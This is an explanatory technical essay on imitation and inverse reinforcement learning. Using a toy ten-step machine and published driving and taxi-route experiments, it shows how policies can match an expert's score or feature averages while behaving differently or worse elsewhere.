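# Can a policy match a target score and still behave badly elsewhere?

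## What it means to match a score, and what that leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of what it does. Imitation learning trains it on an expert's demonstrations. In both fields, people mostly judge the result by a summary of behavior, such as an average reward, a list of average measurements, or the share of outputs that fall in some category. Many training objectives make matching a summary the goal, where the target is either the expert's average or a number the designer chose. Any behavior that matches the target satisfies the objective.

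Very different behaviors can get the same score. A driver who holds 60 and a driver who spends half the time at 20 and half at 100 have the same average speed, and average speed alone gives no reason to prefer the steady one. So for any objective that matches a score, we need to know what it matches, what it leaves unconstrained, and whether training leads to bad behavior there. Mathematics can usually answer the second question, but the third requires experiments, and people often confuse the two without noticing.

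### A machine that runs ten steps

A toy example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A machine runs for ten steps, and at each step the operator chooses action A, which has no penalty, or action B, which has a penalty of 1. The expert operator tosses a coin to choose the first action and then alternates. Half of the expert's runs are ABABABABAB and half are BABABABABA, so every run has a total penalty of 5.

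A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the pieces of words it produces one at a time. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state and perhaps the step number. The expert's policy is history-dependent because its choice at step six depends on its choice at step five.

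A *trajectory* is one complete run of a policy, the sequence of states and actions from start to end:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_H, a_H),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The machine has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible trajectories, and the expert only ever produces two of them.

The *return* is the total reward along one trajectory, and the expected return is its average over trajectories:

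$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)].$$

On the machine, the reward is minus the cost, so the expert's expected return is −5. The *return distribution* $\eta_\pi(g) = \Pr(G(\tau) = g)$ gives the probability of each possible return $g$. The expert's distribution puts probability 1 on −5. The *imitation gap* $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$ is the expert's expected return minus the learner's.

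Often nobody knows the reward, and then a common move is to match measurements instead. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used features of driving such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the average totals of such features $\phi$ over a trajectory:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{h} \phi(s_h, a_h)\Big].$$

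(Abbeel and Ng also discount later steps, which doesn't change the idea.) If the true reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$ of the features, the expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. So if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, a learner whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's also has an expected return within ε of the expert's. The main attraction of the method is that the learner never needs to find out the weights. Each feature expectation is a *moment*, the average of some function of behavior.

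Taking one feature for every combination of state, action and step gives the *occupancy measure*:

$$d^{\pi}_h(s, a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a).$$

The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each state-action pair at each step. When there is no last step, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) adds up the visits over time with a discount that shrinks the later ones. The expected return is the occupancy measure multiplied by the reward and summed, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under any reward that adds up step by step.

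### Matching is a different goal from maximizing

A maximizer looks for the policy with the largest $J(\pi)$, while a matcher looks for one that minimizes $|J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)|$. On the machine, the maximizer's only option is ten A's at cost 0. The matcher has to average 5, as the expert does, and can do so in endless ways.

The difference comes from offsetting. If 0 is the lowest cost there is, then an average of 0 forces every run to cost 0, since nothing can compensate for an expensive run. An average in the middle of the range has no such protection: a cheap run pays for a dear one. (Maximizing only gives this comfort when every run can reach the maximum. In a random environment even the best policy may have awful runs.)

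Ho and Ermon describe apprenticeship learning as a search for a policy that does better than the expert under every cost function in a chosen class. A policy can do so without acting like the expert, and they warn that it generally won't act like the expert if the class is too narrow.

### Learners that match the expert

Learner X tosses a coin once and repeats the chosen action for the whole run, so each run has a total cost of either 0 or 10. Learner Y tosses a fresh coin at every step. Like the expert, both learners average a total cost of 5 and play B with probability one half at each step, so all three have the same expected return and the same occupancy measure at every step.

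Suppose that a run with eight or more B's breaks the machine. The expert never breaks it. Y breaks it in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely trajectories (45 with eight B's, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), or 5.5% of runs. X breaks it half the time.

Abbeel and Ng's well-known method produces X. It collects policies, each optimal for some guess at the weights, until a mixture of them has the expert's feature expectations. One way Abbeel and Ng offer to use the collection is to choose a policy at random at the start of a run, using the mixture's probabilities, and follow it for the whole run. Worked by hand on the machine, with the number of B's as the only feature and "always A" as the starting policy, the method adds "always B", stops, and mixes the two half and half, which gives X.

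Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching is ambiguous because "many policies lead to the same feature counts". Among the distributions over trajectories that match, they chose the one with the most entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. On the machine, this gives all 1,024 trajectories the same probability, as Y does. The method is a principled way to choose, and Y is better than X for the machine's owner, but Y still breaks the machine about once in 18 runs.

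*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that, under mild conditions, every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the counterpart takes each action as often as the original policy does there on average. The paper's example has one state and two actions, one that loops and one that ends the run. A policy that loops exactly nine times and then ends always takes ten steps. Without discounting, its memoryless counterpart ends the run with probability one tenth at every step. It also takes ten steps on average, but a tenth of its runs end on the first step and about 12% last more than twenty.

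Y has the same occupancy measure as the expert, and it is the only memoryless policy that does, apart from differences in states it never reaches. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* relies on this one-to-one link between memoryless policies and occupancy measures, and a theorem in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that two memoryless policies with equal occupancy measures act identically in every state they visit. This is largely reassuring if the expert is memoryless. The expert on the machine uses memory, so anyone who searches only memoryless policies and matches its occupancy measure perfectly will get Y rather than the expert.

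Matching the return distribution would exclude both X and Y, but it would still allow other learners, such as Z, which always plays five B's and then five A's. Every run of Z costs 5, so Z has exactly the expert's return distribution, and it never breaks the machine. But Z always plays B at the first step, while the expert does so half the time, so Z's occupancy measure differs from the expert's. This difference matters when the costs change. If B costs 2 during the first five steps, the expert's runs cost 7 or 8 and average 7.5, and X and Y also average 7.5, but every run of Z costs 10.

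An occupancy match and a return-distribution match each imply the right mean, but neither implies the other, so the criteria can't be ranked in a single order where each includes the ones below. A learner can also meet both and still behave badly. For example, a learner could toss one coin and then play either Z's sequence or its mirror image, five A's and then five B's. It would match the expert's occupancy measure at every step and the expert's return distribution. But if the machine also overheats after three B's in a row, the learner wrecks it on every run. The expert avoids this because it never plays B twice in a row.

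Counting free numbers gives some idea of how much policies can differ and still match a score. A policy for this machine is a set of 1,024 probabilities that sum to 1, so 1,023 numbers are free. Matching the mean removes one, and matching the occupancy measure removes ten. Matching this expert's return distribution is far more demanding because it excludes every trajectory that doesn't have exactly five B's, but that still leaves 252 trajectories.

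### When the freedom does no harm

All of this is consistent with the guarantees, which cover the average of a reward that adds up step by step. If only that average matters, X and Y are as good as the expert. But the guarantees don't cover harms that don't add up this way. For example, whether a particular B breaks the machine depends on how many B's came before it.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) generalized this point in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. Let $d$ be the share of time that a single run spends in each state, and let $F(d)$ measure how far $d$ is from the expert's share. Training usually averages $d$ over runs and then scores the result, which gives $F(\mathbb{E}[d])$. But a user experiences one run at a time, so the average distance they see is $\mathbb{E}[F(d)]$, which is at least as large when $F$ is convex (Jensen's inequality).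 On the machine, X's share of B's averages one half, which is a perfect score, although no single run of X's is close to one half. For a plain reward, $F$ is linear and the two quantities are equal.

Mutti and colleagues also ran a small imitation task with twelve steps, in which the expert spends one third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. The policy that was optimal for the average across runs had a nonzero chance of producing a run that missed this split. A policy optimized for single runs matched the expert in every run because it could use the run's history to choose its actions.

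One repair is to put the relevant history into the state. If the machine had a counter showing the number of B's so far, it would always show one after two steps for the expert, and zero or two for X. An occupancy match over this richer state would exclude both X and Y. The counter only increases the number of situations from ten to 55, but someone has to know to count B's. Recording the whole history doesn't require knowing that, but it produces 1,023 situations in this toy example, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

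### Distances between distributions

Exact matches are rare in practice, so we need to measure how close a near match is. Gibbs and Su (2002) collect the standard measures in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. In the table, $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions, and $F_P(x)$ is the probability that $P$ gives to values up to $x$. In the last columns, $P$ is the expert's distribution of costs and $Q$ is the learner's.

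| Distance | Formula | Plain reading | Expert and Y | Expert and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$ | The largest difference in probability that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | $\int \lvert F_P(x)-F_Q(x)\rvert\,dx$ | The least average distance that probability must travel to turn $P$ into $Q$ | 1.23 | 5 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ | The average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under $P$ | 1.40 | infinite |
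| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$ | Squared differences, each divided by the probability under $Q$ | 3.06 | infinite |

Of these, only Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the costs are. If a learner's runs all cost 5.01, its total variation distance from the expert would be 1, the same as X's, but its Wasserstein distance would be 0.01.

KL and chi-squared divergence are not symmetric. With Y first and the expert second, both are infinite, because Y sometimes produces costs that the expert never does. Both also give more weight than total variation distance to changes in rare outputs. If a policy raises the probability of an output from 50% to 54.9%, or from 0.1% to 5%, the total variation distance is 0.049 either way. But KL divergence from the original distribution is about 31 times larger in the rare case, and chi-squared divergence is 250 times larger.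 This difference matters for language models because training often uses a KL penalty to keep them near a reference model.

The choice of what to compare matters at least as much as the choice of distance. Every number in the table comes from comparing costs. If we instead compare the occupancy measures at each step, all four distances are zero, both between the expert and X and between the expert and Y.

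To look at bad runs alone there is *CVaR*, conditional value at risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, write it for returns as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of runs fail to exceed. In words, it is the average outcome among the worst fraction α of trajectories. For the worst tenth of runs on the machine, the average cost is 5 for the expert, 7.7 for Y and 10 for X.

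### How bad a matching policy can be

The machine is one case, but there is also a general limit. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the expert averages 0.9. A learner with the same average can get a return of 0 at most 10% of the time.

Markov's inequality gives the answer. The shortfall $1 - G$ is never negative and averages 0.1, so it can reach 1 in at most 10% of runs:

$$\Pr(G = 0) = \Pr(1 - G \ge 1) \le \frac{0.1}{1} = 10\%.$$

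A learner can reach this limit by completing nine runs in ten perfectly and failing the other one completely. By the same arithmetic, up to 20% of runs can have a return of 0.5 or less.

Now let the learner also match the expert's standard deviation, and let that be 0.05. The all-or-nothing learner has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it no longer qualifies. The tool here is Cantelli's inequality, which Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, prove in one line. A variable lands $v$ or more standard deviations to one side of its mean with probability at most $1/(1+v^2)$. A return of 0 lies 0.9/0.05 = 18 standard deviations below the mean, so

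$$\Pr(G = 0) \le \frac{1}{1 + 18^2} = \frac{1}{325} \approx 0.3\%.$$

One extra number cuts the worst case by a factor of more than thirty. It also lowers the limit for returns of 0.5 or less from 20% to about 1.5%.

The chance of total failure doesn't go to zero, though. Ion and colleagues also give a distribution that attains the bound and stays within the allowed range. Its return is 0 once in 325 runs and about 0.903 otherwise. A learner with this distribution would fail totally about three times in a thousand runs, even though its mean and standard deviation both match the target exactly. Whether that 0.3% failure rate is acceptable depends on what a return of 0 means in practice, and it probably is acceptable for a translation but not for a car.

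These are upper bounds, and an actual policy can be far below them. For Y, Cantelli's inequality allows eight or more B's in up to 22% of runs, while the true rate is 5.5%.

### Whether training finds the bad matches

So far we have only established that X and the learner that fails once in 325 runs exist. Whether a training procedure that people use, started the way people start it, ends up at such a policy is a separate question. An algorithm's starting point, its update rule and any added penalties make it favor some matching policies over others. This can make an objective work well even if it looks bad in theory, but it can also make the outcome worse.

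*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that models with the same perfect training score can perform very differently on new data. The study is from supervised learning, where a model predicts labels and there is no policy, but the logic is the same. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained image classifiers until they got every training image right. From the usual random start, a standard network reached 84.8% accuracy on new images. When they trained the same network first on randomly assigned labels and then on the correct ones, it again got every training image right but reached only 56.0% on new images. Bad solutions with a perfect training score therefore exist and are not hard to reach, though plain training from a random start avoided them. Two ordinary precautions, altered copies of the training images and a penalty on large weights, raised the badly started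 network to 94.2%, compared with 94.7% from a random start with the same precautions.

Liu and colleagues tested on new images of the same kind as the training images, so their result doesn't show that training picks a match that behaves well elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) took production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and trained each several times while changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The resulting models scored about equally well on held-out data. But in every application, they performed differently on stress tests, which probe behavior that a system needs in real use.

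If the training data were wrong for the job, all the copies should fail in the same way. Because they failed differently, D'Amour and colleagues concluded that the training score had not determined the behavior and that accidents of the run had. No one had to set up a bad starting point on purpose. One trained model behaving well on a stress test is also rather weak evidence about the training procedure, since a copy trained with another seed may behave badly.

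## Feature matching in inverse reinforcement learning: a simulated driver and taxi routes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an expert's behavior a reward that would explain it. This suits tasks like driving, which many people do well without being able to say exactly how they weigh a safe gap against a minute saved. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive but couldn't confidently specify a reward for driving well. Matching feature expectations requires less than specifying a reward, because someone only has to list the features that matter.

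### From matched features to matched return

The method assumes a linear reward, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with $k$ features between 0 and 1 and unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, for some $\gamma$ below 1. If the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's in ordinary Euclidean distance, then

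$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 has length at most 1.

To find a matching policy, the max-margin version of the algorithm keeps a collection of policies and repeats a loop:

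1. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin $t$.
2. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
3. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning with the reward $w \cdot \phi$ and add the resulting optimal policy to the collection.

The projection version replaces the search for a margin with a projection. It keeps a running point $\bar\mu$, moves it to the point nearest $\mu(\pi_E)$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and the newest policy's feature expectations, and uses $w = \mu(\pi_E) - \bar\mu$ as the next reward weights. Both versions take at most on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds.

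In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from $m$ demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner's return is within ε of the expert's with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Abbeel and Ng's proof bounds the sampling error of each feature separately and adds up the chances of failure. The factor $k$ in front comes from converting the largest single error into a Euclidean distance. For 15 features, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) later made the dependence on $k$ logarithmic. Both bounds are for the worst case, and in Abbeel and Ng's grid-world tests, with 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the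 expert.

### Two minutes at the wheel

The driving experiment used far less data than the theorem requires. In the simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than all other traffic, on a three-lane highway. It can steer into any lane or leave the road on either side. Five features record the car's position, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. For each style, the algorithm then ran for 30 iterations, and a person picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

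The table gives the share of time for the expert first and the chosen learner second, in percent.

| Style | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
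| Right lane, swerve off-road around cars | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Off-road right, return to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the learner reproduced every driving style "qualitatively". They had no true reward to score it with. The matches are mostly close, but the learner trained on the nasty style spent 15 percentage points less of its time in the middle lane than its teacher did and hit slightly more cars.

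This is decent evidence that the method works on a small problem, but the person who picked the policy deserves some of the credit. Someone watching a car drive can see when it changes lanes and whether it weaves, and the 15 features don't record either. So the experiment tested feature matching combined with human judgment. The theory shows that once the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection the judge chooses from does as well as the expert, to within ε, under the true reward. But the theory doesn't identify that policy, because the true reward is unknown.

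### Mixtures that nobody would call driving

If no one is available to choose among the algorithm's policies, it uses a random mixture of them. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $k$-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of them, so with 15 features the mixture may need up to 16 policies. None of these policies has to resemble the expert.

Suppose an expert driver on a two-lane road spends half the time in each lane, moving left to overtake and then back. If the two lane shares are the only features, the algorithm can match them the same way it matched the number of B's on the ten-step machine, by mixing two policies, "always left" and "always right", in equal parts. The car then never changes lanes, so it blocks the overtaking lane on half its trips and sits behind trucks on the other half.

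Replacing a mixture with a single policy does not always change how it behaves. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn any mixture into one memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, by averaging its actions state by state. On the ten-step machine, this would turn the learner that repeats one action for the whole run into one that tosses a coin at every step. But if every trip on the two-lane road begins at a ramp, the new policy goes left or right there with equal probability. In the left lane it copies the only driver who is ever there, the one who always stays left, so it drives exactly like the mixture.

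The nice driver never collided, so a learner that matched its collision average exactly would never collide on any trip. The nasty driver collided 11.7% of the time. A learner could match that average by colliding constantly on about one trip in nine and never on the rest, if the road allowed it. Matching therefore protects best against things the expert never does, provided they are among the matched features.

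Matching feature averages also doesn't constrain timing, since the share of time spent in each lane is the same whether the car changes lanes before or after a slow truck. It doesn't constrain which features occur together either. Suppose it rains half the time and an expert drives fast half the time, but never in the rain. A learner that drives fast only in the rain has the same two averages. Excluding that learner requires adding "fast and raining" as a separate feature, and 15 yes-or-no features have 105 such pairs.

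### Features nobody listed

Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that isn't quite linear in the features. If an error $e(s)$ is left over in each state, they write, performance degrades gracefully: the learner loses at most an extra amount of the order of the largest $|e(s)|$. Syed and Schapire spell out the corresponding term for their own algorithm. With $\varepsilon_R$ as the largest error that the best possible weights leave in any state, it is

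$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the error can recur at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in Abbeel and Ng's grid worlds, the term is 200 times the error in a single state.

The guarantee becomes empty in a simple case. Suppose the true reward is −1 whenever the car is dangerously close to a cyclist and 0 otherwise, and the feature list contains only lanes. Each lane has both safe and dangerous states, so any weighting of the lanes gets the reward wrong by at least ½ in some state. The error term is then at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the whole difference in return between a car that never endangers a cyclist and one that always does. If the cyclists accounted for only a twentieth of the reward's range, the term could be as small as a twentieth of that difference. "Graceful" is therefore a fair description when the missing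 features matter little, but a perfect match on the listed features doesn't show whether they do.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example in which a policy matches an expert perfectly but behaves as badly as possible. Five cells in a row have rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert moves right as fast as possible and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. A policy that heads left and alternates between the first two cells passes through the middle just as often, so it matches the expert exactly while earning the lowest possible return. A worse teacher is safer here. If the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, the learner's worst exact match alternates between cells 2 and 3, which earns a much higher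 return than alternating between cells 1 and 2.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with teaching risk, which is the most the true reward can change, per unit of change in the true features, when the learner can't see the change. Teaching risk is 0 when the learner's features are enough to express the true reward, and it reaches its maximum of 1 in the five-cell example. If two policies look identical to the learner, their returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their true feature expectations.

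They also gave learners random views of a 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features and trained them with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Results varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts. But learners often did well even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative. The mirror-image policy in the five cells proves that bad matches exist, but the grid tests suggest that an ordinary algorithm often doesn't produce them, at least when the missing features are random. A designer's omissions may not be random, because people tend to forget things that have never gone wrong.

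Haug and colleagues' remedy is to teach features as well as behavior, for instance by fitting another sensor to the car. Choosing the feature that most lowers the risk clearly beat choosing one at random, but the teacher has to know the true reward to compute the risk.

### Chasing the star

So far the learner has been able to match every feature on the list. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a learner that can't. A human plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't learn to do reliably. The score is also one of the features, and the learner could score as well as the human. But the two players differ in how often they collect the star, so the algorithm may choose stars as the reward, and a learner trained on that reward can end up with very few points.

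In an invented example of how this happens inside the projection algorithm, both features run from 0 to 1, and the human gets 0.9 for score and 0.5 for stars. The learner can play for score, which gets (0.9, 0), or for stars, which gets (0.1, 0.4). If it starts by playing for score, it already matches the human on that feature, so the next reward is for stars alone and the next policy scores only 0.1. The mixture nearest the human then plays for stars a quarter of the time and averages (0.7, 0.1). If only score mattered, the learner has lost 0.2 of it for a slightly closer overall match to the human.

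The ε guarantee isn't violated, because it never applied. It needs a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, and here none exists. Christiano's example is a thought experiment, but learners that can't copy their teachers are common in robotics. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, mention cars that don't recognize hand gestures at intersections, and humanoid robots whose bodies differ from ours. Their best general guarantee for this setting contains the term

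$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi}\|d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\|_1,$$

where the minimum runs over the policies that the learner can actually carry out. More demonstrations don't shrink this term.

Christiano would change the demonstration instead. The human looks at what the algorithm uses to tell the players apart, stops collecting stars, and tries to score well without revealing who is playing. Then the algorithm trains again. With a linear reward, the human might just read the weights, but Christiano expects the general case to be much harder because people may find it difficult to play like a machine.

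### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire point out that a successful match guarantees the learner will do neither much worse nor much better than the expert, so a learner that matches a poor expert will also be poor.

They remove the ceiling by adding a little knowledge. People who can't weigh speed against safety still know that collisions are bad and that speed, other things being equal, is good. So Syed and Schapire give each feature the sign that makes more of it better, which means that all the true weights are at least zero, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner then solves

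$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1}\; w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\big).$$

In words, this is the largest advantage over the expert that a policy can be sure to have whatever the true weights are. The value is never negative, and it is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. Their algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of features on which the learner does badly and retrains the learner.

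Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm in a similar driving simulator. One expert drove fast and didn't mind collisions, having 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm matched both the speed and the collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. The other expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars (2.23 collisions per second) and kept leaving the road. The projection algorithm copied all of this, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and did neither. Their algorithm behaved the same way with no expert at all, so its behavior in the bad-expert test came from the signs of the reward weights, and the demonstrations had no visible effect.

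More than one policy can satisfy a one-sided guarantee. Syed and colleagues compared this algorithm with a linear program that has the same guarantee and runs much faster. They trained both on three experts and scored them under randomly drawn weights. With the fast expert, whose return averaged 8.25, the older algorithm reached 9.83 and the linear program 8.84. The older algorithm also scored higher with the other two experts. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the expert, the linear program selects poorly among them.

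The guaranteed advantage also depends on the designer knowing the signs of features. If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, the safe course is to list both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature brings the guaranteed advantage back to zero, and the learner returns to mimicry. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study a case where the designer is likely not to know the signs, because there are many teachers and some may like a feature that others dislike.

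In this model, each teacher behaves optimally for its own weights, which are a shared true set plus random noise. A learner that matches the teachers' average feature expectations gets about the same return as following a randomly chosen teacher. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and $d$ features, that return is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $d\sigma$. Plain feature matching is therefore nearly optimal when the teachers' weights differ little.

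Feature matching is also hard to improve on in general. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a worst-case problem with two possible sets of true weights. The teachers split evenly over the same three policies under both sets, but the best policy differs. Even infinitely many demonstrations would look the same under both, so no algorithm can beat the average teacher in both cases. But in tests on one-state problems where the data did determine the answer, their own algorithm could recover the best action even when it wasn't the teachers' most common choice.

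### The least committed match

Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy rule leads to a simple formula for each trajectory's probability. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $f_E$ be the expert's average totals. Under this rule, the distribution over trajectories $P$ maximizes the entropy $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = f_E$.

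The solution takes a few lines. Give each feature constraint a multiplier, collected in θ, and give the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau')}.$$

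The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e$. Training chooses θ to maximize the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient of their average log probability is $f_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau)$, the expert's features minus the learner's. This gradient is zero at the optimum, so the features match there.

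This derivation applies when the outcome of each action is certain. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior. Noothigattu and colleagues credit a 2010 follow-up by Ziebart, based on "causal" entropy, with making the feature match hold without that assumption. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on the same exponential form. Methods that set target shares for a language model's outputs also use this form.

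Suppose the two-lane road is divided into ten stretches, and the expert drives five in one lane and five in the other, changing lanes once. If the lane shares are the only features, the maximum entropy rule makes all 1,024 lane sequences equally likely, as on the ten-step machine. The car now rarely stays in one lane for a whole trip, but it changes lanes 4.5 times on average, compared with the expert's one change.

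Adding the number of lane changes as a feature, with a target of 1, gives each change a weight of −ln 8, or about −2.08. The car then changes lanes with probability 1/9 at each of the nine boundaries between stretches. It never changes on 35% of trips, changes once on 39%, and changes more than once on 26%. Its driving still varies more than the expert's. A mixture that stays in one lane on eight trips out of nine and zigzags at every boundary on the ninth has the same averages, but under maximum entropy the full zigzag has a probability of only about 1 in 387 million.

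The maximum entropy rule avoids extreme behavior that the feature averages don't require, but it does nothing about features that aren't on the list. In Haug and colleagues' five-cell example, every trajectory has a mirror image with the same number of visits to the middle. The rule gives both the same probability, and the learner's expected return is exactly zero, halfway between the best policy and the worst. The rule also gives every possible trajectory some probability, including ones the expert would never choose.

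### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but they described each route with just 22 features: miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. To save computation and limit loops, they considered only a class of reasonably good routes.

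Given a trip's start and end, each model predicted the route.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of real routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
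| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Of the alternatives, the action-based model comes closest to maximum entropy. It assigns probabilities to the next turn rather than to whole routes, so equally good routes can get different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while maximum entropy gives each a third. On the taxi data, maximum entropy made a typical real route nearly three times as probable as the action-based model did, but its predicted routes shared only about one percentage point more of their distance with the real ones.

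These scores measure prediction, and nearly half the predicted routes still fell short of the 90% mark. Some of these misses must be due to the features, because two roads with the same type, speed and lanes have the same features in the model, even if Pittsburgh drivers avoid one of them at rush hour. Ziebart and colleagues proposed adding features for specific roads in future work.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied that idea to 110 million training trips. In nine test cities, a maximum-entropy model with a linear reward on general road features predicted the exact driving route 45.2% of the time. Giving every road segment its own reward term raised this to 49.2%. With the linear reward, accuracy varied by about three points across the four inverse methods compared, almost entirely because one method, maximum margin planning, did worse than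 the others. Among the other three, the list of features affected accuracy far more than the rule for choosing among policies that match those features.

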